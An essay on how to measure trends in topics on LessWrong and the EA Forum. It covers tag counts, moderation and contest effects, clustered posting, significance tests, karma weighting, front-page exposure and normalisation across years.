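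The EA Forum took a more permissive approach in 2026. It requires authors to disclose their use of language models and makes low-quality posts less visible, but leaves readers to decide what to read. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained that many of the 15 to 20 posts listed each day appeared to be AI-generated pieces by brand-new users, and gave the example of a post about an AI turning from a tool into a being. Posts like that raise the EA Forum's count for AI topics, while LessWrong would probably reject most of them. If the EA Forum's count grows faster than LessWrong's, the difference in rules could be the reason.

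### Writing events and links

In November 2025 the organisation that runs LessWrong hosted Inkhaven, a residency whose participants committed to publishing a blog post every day for a month. They could publish on their own blogs, so not all of these posts reached LessWrong, but just ten residents posting there daily would add 300 posts in a month. The site accepted about 500 posts in February 2026. The daily deadline may also lead residents to write about topics they would otherwise have left alone. The "Inkhaven-like posts" tag has only 2 posts, so an analyst would need a list of the residents' accounts to exclude their posts.

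A burst can also reflect real attention. The tag "IABIED" covers 37 posts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People presumably wrote these posts because they had read the book or wanted to argue about it, so an analyst has no reason to remove them. They may still be a poor predictor of the number of posts the following year, when fewer people will be reading the book for the first time.

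Other posts appear on a schedule. In August 2026 the index had 528 posts under "Newsletters" and 494 under "Open Threads". A weekly AI newsletter adds about 52 posts a year whether or not its readers become more interested, and if its author stops, the yearly count falls by the same number.

Some posts only link to work on another site. They show that somebody thought the work was worth sharing with LessWrong's readers, but a link takes a minute to post even when the work behind it may have taken a year. One paper can also produce several posts if its authors announce it, a reader links to it and someone else summarizes it. Counting these posts as separate pieces of research would exaggerate the amount of research.

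Tag listings can help identify link posts. On LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, the entry for a post about booking a conference venue includes the venue's web domain in brackets, which apparently marks it as a link post. But the entry also shows a reading time of four minutes, so the post has a fair amount of its own text. Removing every entry with an outside domain would remove posts like this along with bare links. An analyst could also check the length, though a short post may introduce an important report.

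### Checking a rise or fall

An analyst can start by marking the dates of rule changes on the chart:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Alignment Forum starts reviewing outsiders' submissions | More posts by non-members there |
| April 2023 | LessWrong rejects more contributions from new users | Fewer newcomers' posts, especially about AI |
| March 2025 | LessWrong restricts AI text | Fewer posts, mainly from newcomers |
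| By 18 March 2026 | LessWrong extends automatic rejection to established users | Fewer posts from established users as well |

These dates only approximate the breaks in the data, because moderators often change their practices before or after they announce a policy. A sudden change near one of these dates is a reason to look at new and established users separately. If only newcomers' posts fell after April 2023, the stricter review is a likely explanation. If established users also wrote less about a topic, the review can't be the whole reason, since their posts didn't go through it.

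Counting authors as well as posts shows whether more people took up a topic or a few people wrote more. If a topic goes from 40 posts to 80 and the number of authors also doubles, from 30 to 60, the topic has spread. If there are still 30 authors, the same number of people are writing more, and one of them may have joined a daily writing event. It also matters how many authors are new and how many are returning. A group of new authors who post only once could come from a contest or a course, whereas regulars who switch to a topic are better evidence that it is gaining attention within the community.

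It makes sense to chart the number of posts both with and without contest entries. To find the entries, an analyst can start with the contest's tag, but should also search posts from that period for mentions of the prize. If a rise disappears without the entries, the prize probably caused most of it. Posts that entrants wrote about the topic after the deadline should stay in both versions, because those posts could no longer win the prize.

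## Turning tag counts into a trend

LessWrong's tag index gives one total for each tag, the number of posts from all years that currently carry it. If a topic's yearly posts fell by nine tenths, its total would still rise, and if people stopped writing about it, the total would stay the same. Totals fall only when someone removes a tag or when posts disappear from the site, so they can't show a decline in interest.

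These are seven of the totals from LessWrong's index of 22 August 2026:

| Tag | Subject | Posts | Share of the AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 1,493 | 7.5% |
| AI Control | Safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them | 771 | 3.9% |
| Sparse Autoencoders | A method for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret | 211 | 1.1% |
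| Debate | AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers | 150 | 0.7% |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | Getting a model to report what it "knows" | 128 | 0.6% |
| Iterated Amplification | Using each aligned AI to help build a slightly smarter one | 72 | 0.4% |
| Shard Theory | How training shapes what an AI system comes to value | 72 | 0.4% |

The last column divides by the 20,017 posts under "AI" and assumes that every post in the table has that tag too.

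The totals give a rough idea of how much people have written about each topic over the site's whole history. Interpretability has about twenty times as many posts as shard theory, and uneven tagging is unlikely to account for a gap that big. But an analyst needs the dates of the posts to see when people wrote about each topic. Iterated amplification and shard theory have the same total, but most of the posts on iterated amplification are from 2018 to 2020, while most of those on shard theory are from July 2022 to June 2023.

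### Posts by year

An analyst can use the dates on the tag pages to count the posts from each year. The table below gives these counts for LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* and *Shard Theory* pages, and for the pages on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The copies of the pages are from different days in 2026, so only the years up to 2025 are complete.

| | Iterated Amplification | ELK | Shard Theory | SAEs |
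|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 56 | 24 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 2024 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 105 |
| 2025 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| 2026, until the copy | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| All posts listed | 62 | 109 | 54 | 177 |
| Date of the copy | 7 February | 15 June | 24 March | 24 April |
| Total in the August index | 72 | 128 | 72 | 211 |

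Posts on iterated amplification peaked in 2018, those on ELK and shard theory in 2022, and those on SAEs in 2024. All four topics had far fewer posts in 2025 than in their peak year. The shard theory column leaves out one of the 54 posts, a November 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. Someone evidently tagged it long afterwards, so it can't be evidence of interest in shard theory in 2007.

Each list is shorter than its tag's total in the August index, and new posts probably explain little of the difference. The ELK list has only 5 posts from the first five and a half months of 2026, yet the index total about ten weeks later was 19 higher than the number of posts on the list. Users may have tagged old posts in between, or the index may count posts that the tag pages don't display. Either way, subtracting the length of a list from an index total doesn't give the number of new posts.

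The declines would remain even if all the missing posts were from 2025. SAEs, with 34 posts missing, would then have 76 for that year, well below the 105 in 2024. ELK would have at most 33, shard theory 21 and iterated amplification 11, all below their peaks. The peak years are less certain, since the peak for iterated amplification could move to 2019, and the peak for shard theory to 2023, if most of their missing posts were from those years.

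Calendar years can also hide when a decline happened. Shard theory posts nearly stopped in the second half of 2023, but the yearly total fell only from 24 in 2022 to 20 in 2023. All 24 posts from 2022 appeared in the second half of that year, and 19 of the 20 posts from 2023 appeared in the first half, so the number of posts per half-year went from 24 to 19 to 1.

There are enough posts about SAEs to count by quarter. LessWrong's list has 39 from July to September 2024, 24 from the next quarter and 18 from the first quarter of 2025, nearly all of them from before 26 March, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after negative results. The next three quarters had 12, 6 and 6. The announcement may have discouraged some people, but the number of posts per quarter had already more than halved by then, which the yearly figures don't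 show.

An analyst can also compare copies of the same page from different dates. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page listed 52 posts on 26 March 2025. A year later it listed the same 52 and two more, both published in December 2025. The two methods agree here because nobody added the tag to older posts during that year. When they disagree, the difference shows how much of a tag's growth came from people tagging old posts.

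Older copies of a tag page can also show whether people have since filled a gap in the list by tagging older posts. On 27 April 2024, the newest post on LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page was from 25 July 2023. The copy from February 2026 still lists nothing between that post and one from July 2024. If people wrote about the topic in those months under other tags, nobody had added this tag to their posts by then.

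### Counts, shares and growth rates

The table of posts by year contains counts. A topic share divides a topic's count by all AI posts, or all posts, from the same period:

topic share = topic's posts in the period / all AI posts in the period

A growth rate compares a topic with its own past:

growth rate = (new count − old count) / old count

By this formula, posts on SAEs grew by 1,800% in 2023 and 453% in 2024, then fell by 60% in 2025. The 2023 figure is so large only because there was a single post in 2022. It is best to leave growth rates for small topics out of a ranking, since any topic that goes from one post to five will rank above nearly all others.

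The index doesn't break the AI total down by year, so finding each topic's share of AI posts in 2025 would require a separate count through the site's API. Even without that count, some changes in share can be inferred. SAE posts fell by 60% from 2024 to 2025, so their share of AI posts fell too, unless the total fell by at least 60%. Posts on iterated amplification fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2022, while AI posts increased sharply, so their share almost certainly fell by more than two thirds.

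Counts and shares can lead to different conclusions about the same topic. Suppose that LessWrong has 1,000 AI posts in one year and 1,500 in the next, and that posts about some topic go from 40 to 30:

| | First year | Second year | Change | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% | |
| Posts on the topic | 40 | 30 | −25% | 1.2 |
| Topic share | 4% | 2% | −50% | 2.8 |

The z value is a change divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the change would vary by chance alone. If nothing had really changed, z would be above 2 or below -2 only about one time in twenty.

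For the count, the simplest assumption is that people write their posts independently of one another. The variance of a count is then about equal to the count itself, which gives

z = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) = 10 / 8.4 ≈ 1.2

The fall from 40 to 30 is weak evidence that people had become less inclined to write about the topic, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time.

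For the share, the standard error comes from the two proportions and the number of AI posts in each year:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,500) = 0.02 / 0.0072 ≈ 2.8

Chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in two hundred times. The topic's share of AI posts has very probably fallen.

The figures are consistent, because the share fell mostly as a result of people writing 500 more posts about other things. Even if they had written 40 posts about the topic again in the second year, its share would have dropped from 4% to 2.7%. That growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the share, and the drop of ten posts on the topic accounts for the other third.

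A topic's share can halve without any change in the work on it. If the same group of researchers publishes 40 posts each year while the number of AI posts doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, their share falls from 4% to 2%. This matters for any comparison that spans 2022, when AI posts surged. A falling share shows that the topic makes up less of what readers see on the site, but the number of posts and the number of authors are better evidence of whether people have stopped working on it.

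On the real series, the formula for counts gives a z of 5.2 for the fall in SAE posts from 105 to 42 and 4.1 for the fall in ELK posts from 56 to 20. Shard theory posts fell from 24 to 20, with a z of only 0.6, and then from 20 to 6, with a z of 2.7. Iterated amplification posts fell from 21 to 14 in 2019, with a z of 1.2, so the first year of that decline could easily have been chance, though the decline over the following years was not.

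These values are somewhat too high, because the analyst chose the starting year after seeing the data. The highest year in any series is probably high partly by chance, so the next year will tend to be lower even if interest is constant. Searching the whole tag index for trends creates the same problem, because about ten of every 200 topics in which nothing has changed will still have a z beyond 2.

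### Posts that come in series

A more serious problem with these tests is that posts aren't independent of each other. Paul Christiano, who led work on iterated amplification, wrote 17 of the 35 posts from 2018 and 2019 that LessWrong lists under that tag. He published 16 of them between 1 November 2018 and 6 February 2019, most as part of one long sequence.

Without Christiano's posts, the counts for 2018, 2019 and 2020 change from 21, 14 and 9 to 13, 5 and 9. The peak is still in 2018, but the count then drops sharply and partly recovers instead of declining steadily. The list also appears to include one essay twice, first as a March 2018 link to Christiano's blog, where Ajeya Cotra explained his agenda, and then as a separate post that November, Cotra's "Iterated Distillation and Amplification".

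The SAE list has similar cases. On 19 April 2024, DeepMind's interpretability team posted a progress update as two entries, a summary and the full text. Another author posted "Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?" in December 2024 and again in February 2025.

When authors publish posts in batches, there are fewer independent decisions to write about a topic than there are posts. Suppose every author in the constructed example writes a series of five. The 40 posts then come from 8 decisions, and the 30 posts from 6. The standard errors grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the z for the count falls from 1.2 to 0.5 and the z for the share from 2.8 to 1.2. Chance had seemed very unlikely to explain the drop in the share, but now it plausibly could.

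Batches of five are probably larger than average on LessWrong, where many authors write a single post on a topic, but assuming them provides a useful strict test. The fall in SAE posts passes, with a z of 2.3 instead of 5.2. The fall in ELK posts comes close, with a z of 1.8, while the z for the fall in shard theory posts from 20 to 6 drops to 1.2. At least 8 of the 24 shard theory posts from 2022 are by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), so heavy clustering is a realistic worry for that topic.

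Resampling authors instead of posts works better than guessing the batch size. The analyst draws authors at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original data. Each draw includes all of that author's posts, and the analyst recalculates the counts from the new sample. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the trend depends on who happened to be writing. If the decline disappears whenever a certain author is missing from the sample, the chart mostly reflects that author's posting.

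Contests also cause clustering, and resampling authors wouldn't show that the entries had a common cause. But the contest months are easy to leave out. LessWrong's ELK list has 32 posts from 2022 even without the first quarter, when ARC's prize was running. That is more than from any later full year, so the prize can't be the only reason for the peak.

### Two trend analyses of the EA Forum

People have used tag counts on the EA Forum to test a claim, made by critics and some members of effective altruism, that the movement started with global poverty and later abandoned it for AI and the distant future. If the forum's writers made that shift, it should be visible in the tag counts.

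One forum user downloaded all the posts and sorted their tags into broader categories such as AI, animal welfare, catastrophic risks and global development. The user then plotted each category's yearly number of posts and its percentage of the total. Global development made up a smaller share of posts than in the forum's earliest years, but its share had stayed about the same since 2016. Animal welfare peaked in 2018 and 2019 and then declined a little, and AI seemed to be rising. Overall, the user concluded that there were no clear recent trends and that the changes were small enough to be noise.

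A reader objected that other categories could have given quite different results. For instance, nuclear security and nuclear winter were under "catastrophic risks" but would also have fit under "long-term risks and flourishing". Combining the two categories would make concern about existential risk look much larger. The user had copied the categories from the forum's own list of tags and agreed that splitting the subject this way could make it look smaller than it was.

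The objection is stronger against the sizes of the categories than against the trends. As the reader acknowledged, merging two categories changes the level of the curve but not necessarily its direction. The direction can change if one category grows while the other shrinks, because the changes partly cancel out. The user published the code, so anyone could rerun the analysis with other categories, which would test "no clear trend" better than looking at one set of curves.

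Another forum user kept the individual tags and plotted the ten most common ones by month, from September 2014 to June 2023. The plot shows a clear rise in posts tagged "AI Safety" from around autumn 2021. The share of posts tagged "Global Health & Development" also increased slowly. Half of all "Longtermism" posts were older than the median global health post, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that longtermism came after global health.

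These shares are hard to compare over time because, as the author pointed out, the average number of topics per post rose from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. With that increase, the average tag would appear on 2.4 times as large a share of posts even if people wrote about exactly the same things. The slow increase in the share of global health posts could come entirely from posts getting more tags, and could even hide a real decline.

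One correction is to divide by the number of tags that users applied in the period instead of the number of posts:

share of tags = uses of the topic's tag / uses of all tags

If a tag appears on 40 of 1,000 posts in the first period and 97 of 1,000 in the second, its share of posts rises from 4% to 9.7%. But if posts average 1.6 tags in the first period and 3.9 in the second, as on the EA Forum, its share of all tags is 2.5% in both periods (40 of 1,600 and 97 of 3,900). This correction assumes that the additional tags are spread evenly over all topics. If people mostly added tags for things like career advice and forum events, dividing by all tags would make other topics seem to decline when they hadn't.

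Untagged posts have a similar effect. The EA Forum had many of them in its early years, so the early shares of most topics are probably too low. The author suggested searching titles and full texts to find out what those posts were about.

Both analyses are better at ruling out a dramatic change than at measuring a small one. Either would have shown it if longtermism had nearly replaced global health on the forum, but a shift of a few percentage points could be due to the choice of categories or to tagging habits.

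Some of the movement's work never appears on the forum. According to the first analysis, global development organisations probably often publish their reports only on their own websites, and a reader noted that much AI safety discussion happens elsewhere. A reader of the second analysis suspected that the real shift had happened among people further from the core of the movement, and recommended looking at surveys of which causes they support and where they donate.

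### When a topic changes its label

On the EA Forum, the tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022, and "AI Safety" then took its place. The analyst who made the monthly charts noticed this but didn't know the reason. Taggers had probably come to prefer another name for largely the same subject, so the decline of "AI risk" is unlikely to reflect a sudden loss of interest. The analyst listed merging the two tags as a next step.

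Iterated amplification may be a subtler case. Some of the work that LessWrong users once filed under that tag may now go under the newer "Scalable Oversight" tag, which had 59 posts in August 2026. In April 2026, LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page described its subject as the problem of reliably supervising the outputs of AIs, even when they become smarter than humans. It listed iterated amplification as one variant, along with debate and imitative generalization (a way of training a model to answer questions that people can't check directly). The newer tag is therefore broader, since it covers the problem and several proposed solutions instead of just one.

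If posts that would once have been tagged "Iterated Amplification" are now tagged "Scalable Oversight", the decline in the older tag is partly a change of vocabulary. If all 59 "Scalable Oversight" posts appeared between the start of 2023 and August 2026 and continued the older work, they would amount to about 16 posts a year. Together with the few posts still under the old tag, that would come close to the 21 posts of 2018. If none of the 59 are about amplification, the decline is as steep as it looks.

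The available examples suggest an answer somewhere in between. A July 2023 post titled "AIS 101: Task decomposition for scalable oversight" is on the iterated amplification list, so at least one author was already using the new term for work that fitted the old tag. A 2024 log on the Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* page shows users applying the tag to posts about debate experiments and about weak language models judging strong ones. These are related to amplification, but a strict reader wouldn't count them as work on it. Settling the question would require reading the 59 posts and deciding which would have received the older tag in 2018.

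The meaning of the newer tag has also changed. Until at least December 2025, LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page defined scalable oversight as an approach to AI control in which AIs supervise each other, and noted in a footnote that people used to regard it as a set of alignment techniques. The April 2026 definition no longer mentions control. A tagger following the December definition might have left out a post about humans supervising a model directly, which the April definition would cover.

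When a topic gets a new tag, its posts may keep the old one too. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, an editor wanted a more general tag than "Logical Induction", which is about one method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved yet. The editor considered renaming the tag, but instead created "Logical Uncertainty" and added it to every post tagged "Logical Induction". The new tag therefore started with years of older posts, and anyone who added the two tags' counts together at that point would have counted every "Logical Induction" post twice. The editor also noted that some of the posts weren't really about logical induction, so the copying carried old tagging mistakes over to the new tag.

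### Grouping tags

Successor labels call for the same treatment as duplicate tags, which is to count them together as one topic. The choice of tags can alter the curve completely, as the data for iterated amplification and ELK show. Christiano worked on both, so someone who wanted to know how much attention his research received might put the two tags together:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
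|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Amplification | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ELK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 56 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Either tag | 21 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 61 | 23 | 12 | 15 |

Two posts from 2022 have both tags, so the combined count for that year is 61, not 63. The count for the iterated amplification tag fell almost continuously after 2018. The combined count peaked in 2022, and in 2025 it was still one post higher than in 2019.

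Both curves are accurate, but they measure different things. ELK is a separate problem from the one iterated amplification was meant to solve, so the combined curve would mislead someone who wanted to know whether people still believed in amplification as a method. The "Factored Cognition" tag would be a better addition for that question. According to LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* page, it is an approach that breaks reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and it is related to iterated amplification. Some posts, such as "A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate", have both tags.

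An even broader group could include "Scalable Oversight", "Debate" and "Humans Consulting HCH", a thought experiment about a person who answers questions with the help of simulated copies of the same arrangement. Together with "Iterated Amplification" and "Factored Cognition", these tags total 352 posts in the August index, counting a post once for each of the tags it has. "Debate" has 150 of them, so the group's curve might be a poor measure of interest in amplification.

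An analyst can use groups of tags that software has already put together instead of choosing the tags by hand. *New tool for exploring EA Forum and LessWrong* introduces Tree of Tags, a website that divides a forum's posts into two branches and lists the main tags of each. Users pick a branch, which is then divided in two again, and so on. Each branch has a permanent address and keeps the same theme as the tool adds new posts, so an analyst could return a year later and count the posts again.

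In one of the tool's trees from around the end of 2022, a branch of 37 posts combined "Iterated Amplification", "Humans Consulting HCH" and "Delegation". The neighbouring branch had 28 posts under "Debate", "Factored Cognition", "Adversarial Collaboration" and "Ought", an organisation that worked on factored cognition. Most researchers would probably accept these as sensible groups. Another tree put "Debate" and "Factored Cognition" in a branch of 69 posts that also included "Memory and Mnemonics" and "Air Conditioning". An analyst who used that branch to measure interest in AI debate would have counted a post about a plan for testing an air conditioner.

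The tool's branches also differ from the tags they are named after. In December 2022, the tool divided a branch of 43 posts into 26 for "Iterated Amplification" and 17 for "Humans Consulting HCH". The two counts add up to 43, so each post seems to go into only one branch, which prevents double counting. But 57 posts from before that date now have the "Iterated Amplification" tag, more than twice the 26 in the branch. Some of them may have received the tag later, and the tool had probably put others in a different branch because of their other tags.

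Software that groups tags is therefore most useful for suggesting which ones to count together. Another EA Forum user made an app that shows how often any two topics appear on the same post, based on about 10,000 posts up to Christmas 2022. If two tags nearly always appear together, including the second will hardly change the count. If they rarely appear together but their descriptions cover the same subject, one may be replacing the other, and the analyst should check whether the first declines as the second grows.

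It's safest to choose the group of tags before looking at the curves. Five related tags have 31 possible combinations, and someone who tries them all can probably find one that rises and one that falls. Publishing the list of tags with the chart lets readers try a different combination, as they could with the EA Forum analysis that came with its code.

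## What karma and comment counts measure

A tag count weights every post equally, whether hardly anyone opened it or hundreds of people voted and commented on it. To include readers' reactions, analysts can add up a topic's karma or comments instead of its posts. These totals come closer to measuring readers' interest, but they also depend on who voted and how many people saw the posts.

### How votes add up

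LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. One click gives an ordinary vote, and holding the button down gives a strong vote. The voter's own karma determines how much the vote is worth. According to jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*, a LessWrong page last edited in April 2024, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Strong votes range from 1 to 16 points:

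| Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote | Voter's karma, at least | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose ten readers upvote each of two posts. The first post's readers all have less than 1,000 karma and cast ordinary votes worth 1 point each, so the post gets 10 points. The second post's readers all have between 10,000 and 25,000 karma. Six of them cast ordinary votes worth 2 points each and four cast strong votes worth 9 points each, so the post gets 48 points, almost five times as many from the same number of people.

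The score also includes the author's own vote. A user commenting on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* mentions that authors strongly upvote their own posts by default. A newcomer's post therefore starts at 1 point, and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10. Twenty posts by authors with 25,000 karma would give a topic 200 points before anyone else had voted.

Karma can also hide disagreement, because downvotes subtract from it. If every vote is worth 1 point, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same 20 points as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The first post has 80 votes and the second has 20, which a reader can see by hovering over the score. An analyst who wants to know how many people reacted to a topic should add up votes as well as karma.

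People differ in how they use strong votes. The EA Forum post *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* argues that some users probably strong-upvote everything they write, while others never do because it feels impolite. The LessWrong user who mentioned the default also checked six weeks of their own votes. They had strongly upvoted between 5% and 25% of posts and almost no comments, but said they often used strong votes in controversies about the community. If many users vote like this, community disputes get more karma per voter than technical posts do.

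*Revisiting the karma system*, another EA Forum post, objects that weighted voting lets a small number of people decide what others see. Its author already had a strong vote worth 5 points after writing fewer than a dozen top-level posts. A reply to *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a LessWrong post against the system, defends it, arguing that new writers have kept arriving and earning influence, and that most people on the internet shouldn't have an equal vote there. For statistics, the weighting has the benefit of keeping karma closer to what established users want if a popular article sends thousands of new accounts to the site, because each new account's vote counts for little. Karma is then a worse guide to what the newcomers want.

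### Alignment Forum karma and agreement votes

Posts on the Alignment Forum have a second karma score, which comes only from people who can vote there. When one of them votes on the LessWrong copy of a post, both scores change. The Alignment Forum score is therefore the better measure of what that smaller group, mostly researchers, valued. Adding the two scores would count those votes twice. Subtracting one from the other can also mislead, because a vote may have a different weight in each score.

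After a trial in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), the LessWrong team announced on 24 June 2022 that comments in all new threads would have an agreement vote separate from the karma vote. A reader can now upvote a comment for making a good argument and still mark that they disagree with its conclusion. Agreement votes don't affect anyone's karma, and posts don't have them.

This makes comment karma from before and after June 2022 hard to compare. One user who disliked the change said they used to vote on roughly the product of how glad they were that a comment existed and how much they agreed with it. If others did the same, the karma of older comments partly measures agreement. The karma of newer comments may reflect agreement less, though some users predicted that the two scores would still usually rise and fall together.

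### Exposure

People can only vote on posts they come across. Since the 2017 relaunch, LessWrong has ordered the latest posts on its front page with a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News, which *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives as

ranking score = karma / (age + b)^a

where a and b are constants. New posts start near the top and sink as they age, but karma slows the fall. A post that gets a few votes early on stays visible for longer, so more people have a chance to vote for it. Two posts that readers would have liked equally can end up with very different scores if one of them went up on a busy day.

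In January 2023 the LessWrong team began adding 10 points to the karma of Rationality and World Modeling posts when ranking them for readers who hadn't chosen their own settings. The displayed karma doesn't include these points. The boost helped posts most when they had little karma. It doubled the ranking score of a post with 10 karma but raised that of a post with 100 by only 10%. If Rationality posts gained karma relative to AI posts after that date, the boost could be part of the reason.

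Moderators also affect how many people see a post. They divide posts into "Frontpage" and "Personal", and the list of latest posts shows only Frontpage posts by default. Frontpage posts are supposed to be of lasting interest, so posts about recent events or the community itself tend to be Personal and easier to miss. Some posts about AI news and politics therefore probably miss out on votes that posts about alignment theory would get.

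Each week the moderators also select about three Frontpage posts as "curated". These posts get a star and go out to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Usually more than half open the email, so curation can bring a post about 15,000 more potential readers. The karma a post gains afterwards therefore isn't independent evidence that the moderators chose well. For small topics, it's worth checking whether one or two curated posts account for most of the karma.

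The front page has also become more personalised. By default, logged-in readers get a feed that takes half its posts from the usual ranking and half from a recommendation system. In early tests, people who saw recommendations clicked 20–30% more often than a control group, but the team found that the system had achieved this by showing clickbait. It must now take about half of its recommendations from posts more than a year old. Old posts can therefore get new readers long after they would have left the front page, although readers vote on them much less than on new ones. The team also found that people voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. This makes it harder to use karma as a measure of quality, because votes don't reliably correct for a catchy title.

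### How early votes influence later ones

A high score may itself make people more likely to upvote. This is hard to detect in ordinary data, since a post with many early votes may simply be good. For *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor therefore assigned false votes to comments at random. MIT News reports that they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between comments with and without a false vote had to come from that vote.

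The false upvotes made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. False downvotes had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct them. The size of the upward bias depended on the topic and on whether the opinions came from friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

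LessWrong may have a similar bias. Authors' default votes give some posts a larger head start than others, and the front page adds to any early lead. But the experiment was on comments at a different site, and some LessWrong users vote in a way that would counteract herding. In a comment on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a user wrote that they often voted to move a score towards what they thought it should be. If two comments both deserved about 10 points and one had 18, they might strongly downvote that one and leave the other alone. Someone who votes this way won't upvote a good post that already has the karma they think it deserves, so early votes partly replace later ones.

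The 25% figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about small differences in LessWrong scores, especially between topics with only a few posts, but it can't be used to correct the scores. In topics with many posts, lucky and unlucky starts should roughly cancel out, unless herding is stronger for some subjects than for others, as it was in the experiment.

### Comparing karma across years

The highest-scoring LessWrong post of 2025, "The Company Man", has 785 points, and the fiftieth-highest has 304. ARC's 2021 post on eliciting latent knowledge has 230, which would not put it in the 2025 top fifty. The voters in 2021 and 2025 differed in number and in the weight of their votes, so these scores don't show that readers in 2021 cared less about ARC's report than readers in 2025 cared about the fiftieth post.

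More voters produce higher scores even if each is no more enthusiastic than before. Votes also gain weight as voters collect karma, so the same enthusiasm adds more points. When a user goes from 900 to 10,000 karma, their ordinary votes rise from 1 point to 2 and their strong votes from 5 to 9. A smaller change had the opposite effect in February 2020, when LessWrong lowered the maximum value of an ordinary vote from 3 points to 2.

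Users call the general increase karma inflation. *Revisiting the karma system* attributes it to weighted votes and argues that it strongly favours recent posts. In *Follow and filter topics*, the EA Forum team admitted that its own ranking hadn't kept up with inflation. The team had been subtracting a fixed amount of karma from posts about the community, which made less difference as scores rose, so it switched to a percentage. Fixed karma cutoffs, like the 25 points in the 2020 tagging campaign, have the same problem over long periods, but they work for comparisons over a few months, like the 2022 analysis of AI posts.

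The simplest remedy is to compare each post only with others from the same year:

percentile = posts from that year with less karma / all posts from that year

Suppose a post from 2018 and one from 2025 both have 60 points. If 1,425 of the 1,500 posts from 2018 have fewer points, the older post is at the 95th percentile for its year. If 4,800 of the 6,000 posts from 2025 have fewer, the newer post is at the 80th. The older post did better relative to other posts from the same year.

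An analyst can apply this to a topic by finding the share of its posts that rank in the top tenth of their year. The expected share is 10%. If 8 of a topic's 40 posts are in the top tenth, its posts reach that level twice as often as average. Changes in the number of voters have little effect on this measure, because they affect every post from the year.

Percentiles are also flawed, because they depend on which other posts are in the ranking. If moderators start rejecting weak posts, as LessWrong's did in 2023, those posts no longer fill the bottom of the ranking and the remaining posts' percentiles fall. Percentiles also can't show that the whole site is getting more attention, since half of all posts will always be in the bottom half. Posts from December have had less time to collect votes than posts from January, so it's best to wait a few months after a year ends before ranking its posts.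 An alternative is to compare each post's score with how active the forum was when the post appeared, as one analysis of the EA Forum did.

### Total, mean and median

An analyst who has the scores must still combine them into one number per topic. Suppose a small topic has six posts with scores of 6, 8, 19, 27, 36 and 147, taken from six posts that LessWrong lists for 31 December 2025. Another topic has ten posts with 25 points each.

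| | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six posts, one very popular | 243 | 40.5 | 23 |
| The same without the popular post | 96 | 19.2 | 19 |
| Ten posts with 25 points each | 250 | 25 | 25 |

The topic with the popular post is far ahead on the mean but slightly behind on the total and the median. Removing that post cuts the topic's total by 60% and its mean by more than half, but lowers its median only from 23 to 19.

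The median is the best guide to how readers receive a typical post on the topic. The total shows how much approval the topic drew, but it also rises with the number of posts, so a topic can lead just because people write about it a lot. The mean is the least useful of the three for small topics, because one hit can dominate it. But a single widely read post may be a topic's most important event of the year, and it would barely affect the median. Publishing the total with and without the top post shows readers how much of it came from that post.

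### The annual review as a check

Every year, LessWrong users vote again on posts at least a year old. This annual review addresses several weaknesses of karma. By then the excitement of publication has passed, and readers may know whether a prediction came true or whether anyone used the method a post proposed. The same users also vote on the posts during the same few weeks, so publication date matters less.

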